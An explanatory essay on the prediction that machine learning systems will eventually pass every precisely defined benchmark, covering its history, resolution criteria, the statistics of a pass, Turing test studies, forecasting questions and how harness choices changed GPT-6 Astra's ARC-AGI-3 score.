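# Will machine learning systems pass every precisely defined benchmark, and in what order?

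## What the prediction says

Many people who follow artificial intelligence expect machine learning systems to eventually do every narrow task that someone can define precisely and score. This prediction has no single author. Forms of it date from the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers have restated it more boldly since language models began to master new tests within months of the tests' release. Whether it is true depends heavily on how it is worded. One version is close to a truism, another is certainly false, and the versions in between are the ones worth debating.

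### Benchmarks and the systems that take them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare systems. A narrow benchmark covers one kind of task, such as competition mathematics or folding shirts. The GPQA benchmark consists of graduate-level science questions, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly.

Most of these systems acquire their abilities through machine learning. Engineers build a program with a very large number of adjustable values instead of writing out rules for the task, and a training procedure gradually changes those values to improve the program's outputs on the training data. Researchers keep the test data separate, because a system that has already seen the questions may only be recalling the answers. They use the term "contamination" for test questions or answers that end up in the training data. Nguyen, in *The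 Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds a second condition for a trustworthy score, which is that the system must have learned the concept the benchmark's makers intended. He cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily in front of grass than on a beach.

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it to follow requests, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries solutions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. An agent is a language model inside software, called a harness, that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can run a program, read the result and try again.

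### The wording

The prediction is that for every precisely defined narrow benchmark, some machine learning system will eventually pass it. A system passes if it reaches a required threshold under specified test conditions, both stated in advance.

"Precisely defined" can be read strictly or loosely. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which launched AI as a field, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) called a problem well defined if a machine-like procedure can test whether a proposed answer is valid. Sudoku meets this strict standard, but the International Mathematical Olympiad does not, because school pupils write proofs that people must mark. A looser standard admits any task with a written marking procedure that different markers apply with much the same result. The Olympiad meets this one, since two judges mark each solution from an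 extensive rubric, as Greg Burnham explains in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. The looser standard extends the prediction to more tasks but leaves more room to dispute whether a system passed.

Two entries in a list of narrow tasks by Grace (2016) differ in how precisely they are defined. The first requires a system to play several dozen Atari games at or above a human level, which she recalls as 75% of a professional game tester's level, after about as many attempts as a person would need. This sets a score, a comparison group and a limit on practice. The second is to correct grammar as well as a native speaker, as well as an expert, at some lower level, or merely without catastrophic failures. A system could meet the last of these standards years before it matched an expert. It is also unclear how narrow the Atari task is, because the games could count as one benchmark or several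 dozen. Grace requires human-level play in all of them, so a system would fail if it fell short in one game, whereas an average across games would let strong play in one offset weak play in another.

How the prediction applies to chess depends on what counts as a "machine learning system". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. It relied largely on programmed search, examining around 200 million positions a second and rating them with a formula that its engineers, helped by strong players, had mostly designed by hand. Shunyu Yao (2025), in *The Second Half*, lists search as the innovation behind that milestone. Twenty years later the laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and adjusted a neural network according to the results. AlphaZero also searched through possible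 moves, but it learned how to rate positions through training.

A forecast that "a computer" would beat the world chess champion came true in 1997, when Deep Blue did it. If the forecast had required a system that learned the game, Deep Blue would not have counted, and AlphaZero arrived two decades later. AlphaZero would still not literally satisfy that forecast, because it proved its strength against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and never played a match against the reigning human champion. Nguyen observes that a language model that can call outside tools takes on the reliability of those tools. An agent with access to Stockfish would therefore play superb chess without having learned to, and whoever states the prediction has to decide whether such an agent counts.

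The prediction has to specify the conditions for passing a benchmark, or it becomes nearly trivial, because a program that stores the answer key will pass any benchmark that has one. It also has to specify a threshold. People often call a benchmark "solved" or "saturated", but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds no agreed working definition of saturation. The term can mean that systems perform about as well as people, that scores have hit a fixed ceiling, or that the results of the best models no longer differ reliably. A system might match a group of people long before it came near the maximum score, so these definitions can give different dates for when the same benchmark was passed.

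Taken literally, "every" benchmark includes tasks that no system could do, which makes the prediction false. It also includes countless benchmarks that nobody will ever attempt. Serious versions of the claim therefore cover only tasks that are possible, or tasks that people put enough effort into.

### Each benchmark, or all of them

"AI will pass every benchmark" can mean two things. The each-benchmark claim is that for every benchmark *b* there is a system *s* that passes *b* (∀*b* ∃*s*). The single-system claim is that there is one system *s* that passes every benchmark *b* (∃*s* ∀*b*). The single-system claim is much stronger. It implies the each-benchmark claim, since the same system would pass each benchmark, but the each-benchmark claim does not imply it. Deep Blue, for example, could beat Kasparov at chess but could not translate a sentence. If every benchmark had its own specialized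 program, the each-benchmark claim would hold even if no single system passed them all.

A builder can blur the distinction by putting all the champion programs into one package, adding a dispatcher that recognises the task and hands it to the right program, and calling the package one system. This works for any finite list of known benchmarks, but it stops working if the builder must finalise the system before anyone writes the benchmarks. The single-system claim is substantial only with that requirement. Burnham makes a related point about joining many benchmarks into one "mega-benchmark". He thinks that someone could build it, at great expense, but that the main interest is in generalisation, meaning whether success at one task is strong evidence of success at another.

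An intermediate claim is that a single training method can produce systems that pass every benchmark, even if no one system passes them all. DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each, so none of the resulting systems could play all three. Evidence that one training method works on many benchmarks supports the intermediate claim but leaves open whether a single system could pass every benchmark.

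Neither the each-benchmark claim nor the single-system claim implies general intelligence. Both concern tasks with a precise definition and a score, and much of what people do at work has neither. Skill at one task also doesn't necessarily carry over to others. The essay *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* considers a program that translates superbly, which requires understanding both readers and fictional characters, and argues that what it had learned would probably help only a little with robotics or machine vision. General intelligence doesn't imply passing every benchmark either, since people have it and almost none of them could beat a chess champion.

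Experience supports this, with some qualifications. Burnham counts Deep Blue's victory among the achievements that did not signal the arrival of general AI. His colleague Tom Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared when models scored around 50%. Burnham answers that the vast investment in AI since then suggests the scores were a sign of something important. He also proposes testing for generality by keeping two unrelated benchmarks hidden, such as one of routine office work and one of video games, and seeing whether models improve on both at once. He concedes that this test could mislead if a laboratory happened to have bought training tasks that resemble one of the hidden benchmarks.

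### The 1955 conjecture and von Neumann's reply

The idea that precise description is the only real obstacle is as old as the field. McCarthy and colleagues sought funding for a summer project in 1956 based on the conjecture that people could, at least in theory, describe learning and all other features of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. Unlike the benchmark prediction, their conjecture assumes that people can describe all of intelligence precisely. But it is only a claim about what is possible in principle, not a forecast that anyone will succeed.

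McCarthy and colleagues also noted in the proposal that one way to solve a well-defined problem is to try all possible answers in order. This works in principle whenever the answer is on the list, but it is hopeless in practice. If the answer is a text of 100 characters drawn from an alphabet of 30, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ candidates, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Knowing that a problem can be solved in principle therefore settles little. The modern prediction is about whether training can find good answers without that search.

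The best-known precursor of the prediction is a reply attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. Jaynes (2003), a physicist, recalled in *Probability Theory* a 1948 talk on computers in Princeton, at which someone in the audience objected that a mere machine cannot really think. Von Neumann answered that if the questioner would tell him "precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine that did it. Jaynes was at the talk, but the exact words rest on his memory alone, and the book was published 55 years later. A draft from March 1996 already lists the section that contains the story in the published book, "The Thinking Computer", but even that draft came 48 years after the talk.

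The substance has better support, because von Neumann made the same argument at length in a lecture of September 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He relied on a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised neurons. Each neuron fires if it receives enough excitatory signals, one or two depending on its type, and no inhibitory signal. McCulloch and Pitts proved that some finite network of these neurons can carry out any behaviour that a person can define completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann concluded that a behaviour can pose a difficulty in principle only if people are also unable to describe it.

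He then added two reservations that admirers of the Princeton reply tend to leave out. First, the network might be too large to build. Second, he already thought in 1948 that although one can describe "every element separately", it was far from clear that one could describe behaviour as a whole. His example was vision. One can specify how to recognise a triangle, then triangles with curved sides, then triangles with gaps in their outlines, but the list keeps growing and has no clear boundary. He suspected that the simplest complete description of visual analogy in general might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

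The theorem also differs from the benchmark prediction because McCulloch and Pitts needed a full description of the behaviour, meaning which outputs should follow which inputs, while a benchmark supplies only a way to recognise success. For example, anyone can define "beat the world chess champion" exactly without knowing which moves would do it. Jaynes read von Neumann's reply in this narrower sense, writing that the operations a machine cannot perform are those that we cannot describe in detail or that would take infinitely many steps. The modern prediction also covers tasks that people can write a test for but don't know how to do.

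### Modern statements

The AI researcher Jason Wei comes closest to stating the prediction outright. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he writes that AI will solve all tasks that are "possible to solve and easy to verify". The claim applies to each benchmark that meets both conditions. The first condition excludes tasks that no system could do, but it also makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always suggest that an unsolved task is impossible. Wei makes a riskier prediction in the same essay. He expects every solvable problem whose answers are, among other things, quick to check and easy to rank to be solved "in the next few years".

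Upadhyaya, in *Moneyball, Moore's Law, and the Inevitability of AI Progress*, goes further than Wei and says that current methods "will inevitably exhaust any formal evaluation framework", given enough money and research effort. If systems passed some benchmark only after someone invented a quite different kind of learning, Wei's statement would still hold but Upadhyaya's claim about current methods would look doubtful, although he does allow for "algorithmic breakthroughs". He thinks the claim may not extend to literary creativity and scientific intuition, where experts rely on knowledge that they cannot put into words.

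Yao's essay *The Second Half* belongs with the intermediate claim about methods. He argues that reinforcement learning has begun to generalise, so one recipe built on language and reasoning now handles a wide range of tasks. 01Cloud, an engineering blog, summarises his conclusion as a forecast that this standard recipe will quickly solve increasingly hard benchmarks.

Benchmark makers used to rely on tasks that were text-only, easy to grade and doable by experts in several hours, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares that formula obsolete for making hard tests. In Epoch AI's discussion, Adamczewski, who builds a benchmark in which agents must reproduce existing programs exactly, raised the open question of whether an AI system can complete any software project given an exact specification. His best guess was yes for programs of up to about a hundred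 thousand lines, and he declined to make strong predictions beyond that.

### Making "eventually" checkable

Apart from Wei's "next few years", none of these statements sets a time limit, and an unpassed benchmark cannot refute a prediction without one. If a benchmark from 2020 is still unpassed in 2040, a defender can say that some system will pass it in 2041, and can repeat this every year. Only a proof that the task is impossible would settle the matter. The general claim can never be finally confirmed either, because people keep writing new benchmarks. Three narrower forms of the claim can be confirmed or refuted.

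A forecaster might predict that a machine learning system will score at least 90% on benchmark *B* by 31 December 2028, without human help and within a stated budget. The forecaster can attach a probability to this claim, and it will be clear by that date whether it was true. But because the claim covers only one benchmark, a missed date would refute that forecast while being only weak evidence against the broader prediction, and may not change the mind of either a critic or a believer.

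A broader claim concerns the share of benchmarks that systems pass. Let *n* be the number of benchmarks published in a given year that meet a stated inclusion rule, and let *k* be the number of those that some system passes within *N* years of publication. The claim is that *k*/*n* will be at least *p*. With 50 benchmarks from 2026, *N* = 3 and *p* = 0.8, systems must pass at least 40 within three years of each one's publication, and the result will be known by the end of 2029. The list has to be complete at the start, because a list compiled afterwards will tend to omit obscure benchmarks that nobody passed, making the share look higher than it was. The claim also needs a rule for benchmarks that nobody attempts, since counting them as failures would confuse neglect with difficulty. This claim tests the each-benchmark version of the prediction. To test the single-system version, one system,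 fixed before the benchmarks appeared, would have to achieve all *k* passes.

The remaining form is a claim that milestone *A* will be reached before milestone *B*, where a milestone is any named achievement that can be forecast. For example, someone in 1990 might have predicted that a program would beat the world chess champion before one beat a top professional at Go. Deep Blue beat the chess champion in 1997, 19 years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, and the forecaster would not have needed to guess either date. The overall pace of progress doesn't affect such claims, because the order stays the same if everything takes twice as long. The claims need a closing date in case neither milestone is reached, and a rule for ties, since one new model may pass both on the day of its release. A list of ten milestones yields 45 pairs but far fewer than 45 independent tests, because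 a single milestone reached unexpectedly early can make as many as nine of the predictions wrong.

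## How to define a pass that can be checked

Suppose two people bet on whether a machine learning system will score at least 90% on a benchmark by the end of 2028. In January 2029, one of them points to a system that scored 93% in its developer's own test, with ten tries at each question. The other replies that an independent laboratory measured the same system at 84% with one try. Both figures are accurate, and the terms of the bet don't specify which one counts. Forecasters avoid such disputes by writing resolution criteria in advance, which are rules for deciding whether a forecast or bet came true.

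### What the criteria have to settle

The criteria must either identify the exact task set, including its version, because benchmark makers correct and replace tasks, or describe how someone will draw fresh tasks on the day of the test. Fresh tasks cannot have leaked into the training data, but their difficulty can drift. The essay *Toward Better AI Milestones* finds this problem in its own proposal to measure the share of open requests for improvements to public software projects that an AI system can handle. Once AI systems can handle one kind of request, people will use them to clear all such requests. The remaining requests will be those that AI cannot handle, so the score will stay near zero however good the systems become. A frozen list would avoid this, but its solutions would gradually reach the training data.

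The scoring rule must define a correct answer, whether to give partial credit and how to combine the task scores into one number. It should also exclude results that meet the wording for an irrelevant reason. For example, a forecast about the first published book of fiction by a computer would have come true in 1984, when a simple program called Racter produced *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. According to the same essay, the book would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written it.

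Besides the threshold, the criteria must fix the number of attempts, the tools, the time and the budget. A system with web access, a week and a million dollars takes a very different test from one that must answer unaided within a minute, and the choice of harness alone can change a score. If people may help set up the system, the criteria must also state when that help has to stop.

It matters whether the developer or an outsider runs the test. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts a well-known question about the first "weakly general" AI system. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, accepts either a direct demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. Accepting a statement makes the question easier to resolve, because nobody has to pay for an independent test, but it relies on the people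 who gain most from a pass. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

A deadline must specify which event has to happen by the date, because a system might take the test in December and its results might not appear until February. Metaculus uses the date of the first public description of the system and its capabilities.

Finally, the test may disappear. From 1991 the Loebner Prize offered a silver medal to a program that could pass as human in typed conversation. The contest last ran in 2019, so forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) were predicting the date of an award that the organisers could no longer make. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous". To guard against this, criteria can name a substitute test or declare the forecast void. They need a separate clause for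 a test that still exists but that nobody takes.

Questions about AI rarely specify all of this. *Concrete AI Timelines* criticizes their tendency to be long-term, vague and very high-level, and calls for existing benchmarks, concrete metrics and fixed resolution dates. But one of its own examples, about when a single trained model will be "superhuman" on all Atari games, omits the comparison group and the limit on practice that Grace's Atari task includes.

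### Choosing the threshold

A threshold can refer to an average person, an expert, the best human or the maximum score, and the choice can move a forecast by years. On an exam out of 100, members of the public might average 30 and specialists 70, with the best specialist scoring 88. A system that starts at 30 and gains ten points a year would match the average specialist after four years and the best specialist after almost six, and would reach 95 after six and a half.

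An average-person threshold suits tasks that nearly everyone does. For example, AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), a list used in a survey of AI researchers that year, includes transcribing accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical human can. This threshold would be nearly worthless for graduate physics, because most people would be guessing.

A benchmark with an expert threshold must define "expert". The list's laundry task defines it well, since the robot must fold as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. Its translation task sets an intermediate level by comparing the machine with someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating.

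A best-human threshold is clear in chess, which has rankings and a world champion, but less clear elsewhere. The 2016 list required a system to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time. That could mean professional players in general or the single strongest player, and a program could beat most professionals but lose to the champion. In fields without rankings, "best" often means the top scorer among the people the researchers recruited, and the top score will usually be higher in a group of 1,000 than in a group of ten.

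A threshold near the maximum, such as 95%, is cheap and stable because it requires no human participants. For the same reason, a pass doesn't show how the system compares with people. The threshold may also be out of reach if the answer key contains mistakes.

The first three thresholds depend on a human baseline, which is the score a described group of people reached on the same tasks under described conditions. A baseline is trustworthy if the people match the description, are marked by the same rules as the machine, and have the time and tools the criteria allow. They also need a reason to try, because bored participants who click through a test make the machine look better. Researchers should report individual scores too, since a group that votes on each answer often beats its average member.

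The number of people tested also matters. If ten people average 80% and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of the population they represent runs from about 69% to 91%. A system that scores 85% has beaten the average of those ten people but may not have beaten the population's average.

### The arithmetic of a pass

A score on a limited number of tasks is only an estimate of how well a system does on tasks of that kind. Let *p̂* be the share of *n* tasks that the system solved. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to find the underlying success rates that fit such a result, is

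(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a system solves 93 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 86% to 97%. Because the interval includes rates below 90%, the result does not establish that the system succeeds at least 90% of the time. Solving 930 of 1,000 tasks would establish it, because the interval narrows to about 91% to 94%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a system would have to solve at least 96 for the lower end of the interval to reach 90%.

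The criteria must therefore specify whether a system has to solve 90 of these particular 100 tasks or achieve a 90% success rate on tasks of this kind. A score of 93 meets the first requirement, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the run was lucky, but it is not enough to establish the second. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. A benchmark with 1,000 tasks, made up of 100 puzzles in ten near-identical variants each, may provide little more information than the 100 puzzles would.

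The number of attempts can matter even more than the number of tasks. If a system solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A system with a 30% chance per attempt therefore has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. The probability of succeeding on all *k* attempts is *p*^*k*, so a system with a 90% chance per attempt has only a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. It would need a 98.7% chance per attempt to raise that to 90%.

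Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass makes sense when a verifier can pick out the right answer, as when a program has to pass a set of tests. If a person has to choose among ten essays, that person contributes part of the skill. The owner of a robot that carries glasses to the table every evening wants something closer to success every time.

These formulas also fail when attempts are not independent. Suppose a system always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 30%, and ten attempts at each task will still give 30%, not the 97% expected if attempts were independent. Testers can detect this by running each task several times and reporting the results for each task.

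If a fraction *e* of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect solver will score about 1 − *e*, because the marking will reject its correct answers to those questions. With 6% of the key wrong, it will score about 94% and miss a 95% threshold. A score of 99% on that test would be suspicious, because the system would have to reproduce most of the key's mistakes, perhaps by having seen the key.

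### Disputes over the 2016 milestones

In the survey that used AI Impacts' list, researchers estimated when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. That definition makes sense as a question about technology, but outsiders can rarely check what a laboratory could have done. When Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts, he instead used whether each task had been publicly achieved. To allow for the year of work, he compared what had been achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with what the researchers had predicted would be feasible within five and a half years.

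He judged that systems had reached 10 of the milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, a range equal to a quarter of the list. Most of the uncertainty was about what the wording meant and whether published results satisfied it.

Levermore's "Explain" milestone required a system to explain a machine's choice of moves, in any computer game that machines play well, in a way that feels concise and complete to a layperson. He first judged it unmet. A reader objected that ChatGPT had explained its chess moves plausibly, at least until it began to make impossible ones. Levermore himself tested ChatGPT with a game of Scrabble, and it explained its moves well. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, and it clearly described what the program was supposedly doing and why. He changed his verdict to "true".

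This evidence is weak. In Scrabble, ChatGPT explained its own play rather than a strong program's, and in the Atari example there was no play to explain. The evidence also comes from only two or three games, although the criterion covers "any computer game", and from one researcher rather than a panel of laypeople. The criterion's wording is part of the problem, because an explanation can feel complete but be false. A better criterion would name 20 games, supply recordings of strong programs playing them, and measure whether 100 laypeople could predict the programs' next moves better after reading the explanations.

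The sorting milestone required a system to learn to efficiently sort lists of numbers much longer than any in its training data, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore counted it as met because researchers had published an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as C++'s standard routine. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts initially objected that the question required a certain kind of neural network to do it in a certain way, but he later deferred to Levermore on this entry. His objection seems stronger than that concession suggests, because the algorithm hadn't learned how to sort. Engineers had designed the sorting procedure and used machine learning to predict roughly where each number belonged.

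The two men also disagreed about a milestone for writing simple Python programs such as quicksort, a common sorting method. The system was to be "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Codex, a language model for programming, had trained on public code that included many copies of quicksort. Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives during the test, so the training data didn't matter. If "given" also covers training data, Codex had already been given quicksort programs.

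The task of writing a high-school history essay that would receive "high grades" had no marking scale. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one marker gave an essay by the language model GPT-3.5 a 5, or perhaps a 6. Levermore thought this fell slightly short of a high mark, but added that one essay could not show that the model was unable to earn one. If the task had specified an exam board, a minimum grade and a number of essays, it would have been clear what counted as a pass.

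### One name for many Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He left most of the conditions open. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that, by his criterion, the machine does well if interrogators are wrong as often as they are in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often mistake this forecast for the pass mark.

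*Who are you?* reports that in one online game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and guessed correctly 68% of the time. Anyone who set the pass mark at 70% could claim a pass, although Turing specified five minutes and the players talked to only one partner at a time.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several versions of the Turing test, and their results show how much depends on the threshold. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that the language model GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. They described the model as falling short of the human baseline. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people, and called it a pass because judges did no better than chance when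 the model was their partner. The gap had shrunk only from 16 points to 13, so GPT-4 would have failed again by the first study's standard.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran the harder three-party version, in which an interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must decide which is the person. Conversations lasted up to five minutes. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without that persona, their win rates fell to 36% and 38%. Jones and Bergen see no important difference between crediting the model and crediting whoever wrote the prompt, but anyone defining a pass still has to specify whether such a prompt is allowed.

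The choice of judges also changed the result. LLaMa with the persona won 65% of its games against people recruited through Prolific, an online service for research participants, but only 45% against undergraduates from one university. The students shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about local lunch spots.

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This criterion is easier to meet in a small study, because having fewer games makes it harder to show that a model does worse than a person. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with the undergraduates (45%), which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 36% to 55%. The data are compatible with parity, but also with interrogators picking out the human nearly two times in three. To deal with this problem, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, whose 23% win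 rate showed that the interrogators could detect a weak imitation. They also tested whether a model won significantly more than half its games, which GPT-4.5 did in both groups. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems had win rates of at least 50% when suitably prompted.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) shows the weakness of the lenient standard more clearly. The test used Finnish language and culture, so the researchers expected judges to beat chance. The model met the pass criterion they had registered beforehand, but there were only 36 games. Of the 33 judges who reached a final verdict, 17 were right, which gives an interval of about 35% to 67%. Judges who could identify the machine two times in three might have produced the same result.

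None of these results settles the best-known bet on the subject. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) call for three judges, three human "foils" and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The median game in the 2025 experiment lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

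To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. A committee settles the details, with one member for each side and a neutral third. A final session is to take place in 2029, so the outcome won't depend on somebody deciding to hold a test.

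Each session consists of at least three trials, but even these careful general rules do not state how many the computer must pass. A computer with an independent 40% chance of fooling each of the three judges would fool at least two of them in 35% of trials. Leaving aside the ranking, it would have a 73% chance of doing so in at least one of three trials and a 4% chance of doing so in all three. The committee could therefore decide the bet by choosing how many trials the computer must pass.

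The long interviews have already been useful. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) notes that the contest did not use the test in the bet, and that Kurzweil found the program lacking, although he stood to gain from a pass.

### Metaculus and its ageing components

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI combines four tests. In the early text, one system must:

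- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- reach the 75th percentile of pupils on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
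- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", which rules out a package of four specialised programs. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress during the game.

Some of the components have become harder to check than others. The Loebner condition refers to a contest that no longer exists and whose rules changed over time. For the first contest, the prize committee restricted the topic and tone of the conversations to give the programs a chance. One of the referees later called those restrictions "quite problematic" in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reports that by 2018, each of four judges questioned four pairs of one person and one program, for 25 minutes a pair, and a program had to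 fool half the judges. The 2019 contest had no such judges. Metaculus's administrators have since read the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. That helps, but a forecaster must still decide whether a five-minute test with students is close enough.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers this the hardest of the four components, because a judge who finds one weak point can keep testing it. Some weak points have little to do with ability. A program reveals that it isn't human if it knows the exact population of Norway, and so does a commercial model that politely refuses a dangerous request. The commercial model could fail even if its developers could easily build a version that passed.

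The limit on SAT exams in the training data has become hard to check. A developer could count the exams in a small, curated data set, but developers now train language models on huge collections of web pages, and few publish the contents. Past papers and their solutions circulate widely online, so a model could score far above the 75th percentile and it could still be unclear whether it met the limit. Anyone can check a result on the 1984 video game, but few developers have a reason to produce one, since a company whose model writes software gains little from having it explore the game.

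Because one system must pass all four tests, the date depends on whichever test takes longest to pass. A forecast is therefore partly about whether someone will bother to assemble the evidence, and the date could come well after systems can pass each test.

### A specimen criterion for laundry

*Toward Better AI Milestones* proposes testing whether a robot can walk into a random house and do the laundry with no more help than a house-sitter would get. The team must not have seen the house beforehand, so that it can't rehearse. The following criterion defines part of that task, folding clean laundry and putting it away, precisely enough for two people to bet on. Other numbers would work as long as both sides accept them in advance.

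| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | A robot controlled by a machine learning system can fold and put away clean laundry in homes that are new to it. |
| Tasks | The tester draws 50 homes at random from a pool of volunteers after the developer has handed over the robot. Each household supplies a basket of 20 of its own items. |
| Scoring | An item is correct if it is neatly folded and in the place that the householder chose. Two markers judge photographs without knowing whether a robot or a person did the work, and a third settles disagreements. A home is a success if at least 19 items are correct and nothing is damaged. |
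| Threshold | 46 successes in 50 homes. |
| Attempts | One per home. The robot must then repeat the pass in 50 new homes, with no changes to its hardware or software. Each developer may enter once a year. |
| Tools and help | The householder may give ten minutes of spoken instructions. After that, nobody may control or advise the robot, remotely or in person. It may use outside computers, but nobody may alter the home. |
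| Time and money | 60 minutes per basket. The robot's price, or the cost of its parts if it is not on sale, is at most $50,000. |
| Human baseline | A professional cleaner handles a similar basket in every home under the same rules. If the cleaners succeed in fewer than 46 homes, the tester discards the round and repeats it. |
| Tester | A university or testing institute with no financial tie to the developer or the bettors. It publishes every score and an unedited video of every attempt. |
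| Deadline | The robot finishes its second round by 31 December 2029, and the tester publishes the results by 31 March 2030. |
| Withdrawal | If the tester drops out, the referees appoint another. If no robot enters by the deadline, or nobody can run the test, the bet is void. If robots enter and none passes, the claim is false. |
| Disputes | Each side names one referee, and those two name a third. They decide by majority and may interpret the rules but not change them. |

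The threshold of 46 comes from the Wilson interval. With 46 successes in 50 homes, the interval runs from about 81% to 97%, so a pass is good evidence of a success rate above 80%. With 45 successes, the lower end falls to 79%.

The repeat round makes it less likely that a robot passes by luck. A robot that succeeds in 80% of homes has a 1.8% chance of reaching 46 in one round. If 20 such robots entered and one round were enough, there would be a 31% chance that at least one passed. With two rounds, that chance falls below 1%. But the test also rejects some good robots. A robot that succeeds in 95% of homes will pass both rounds about 80% of the time, but one that succeeds in 90% will pass both only about 19% of the time. A bettor who thinks 90% is good enough for a household robot should ask for more homes or a lower threshold before agreeing to the terms.

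## How test conditions and faulty tests change the result

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same set of puzzle games. The foundation had run the model in two different harnesses, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. Both scores were correct, but only the second would have met the terms of a bet that required 90%.

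### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and goal by acting. People can finish all of the games, but finishing is not enough for full marks because the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

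A language model has access to earlier requests only through what the harness sends back to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, in which the model selects which notes to carry forward, and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer. The adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests in a form outsiders cannot read. It also uses "compaction", which replaces earlier material with a summary when a conversation grows too long.

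OpenAI had explained in July why such features matter. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

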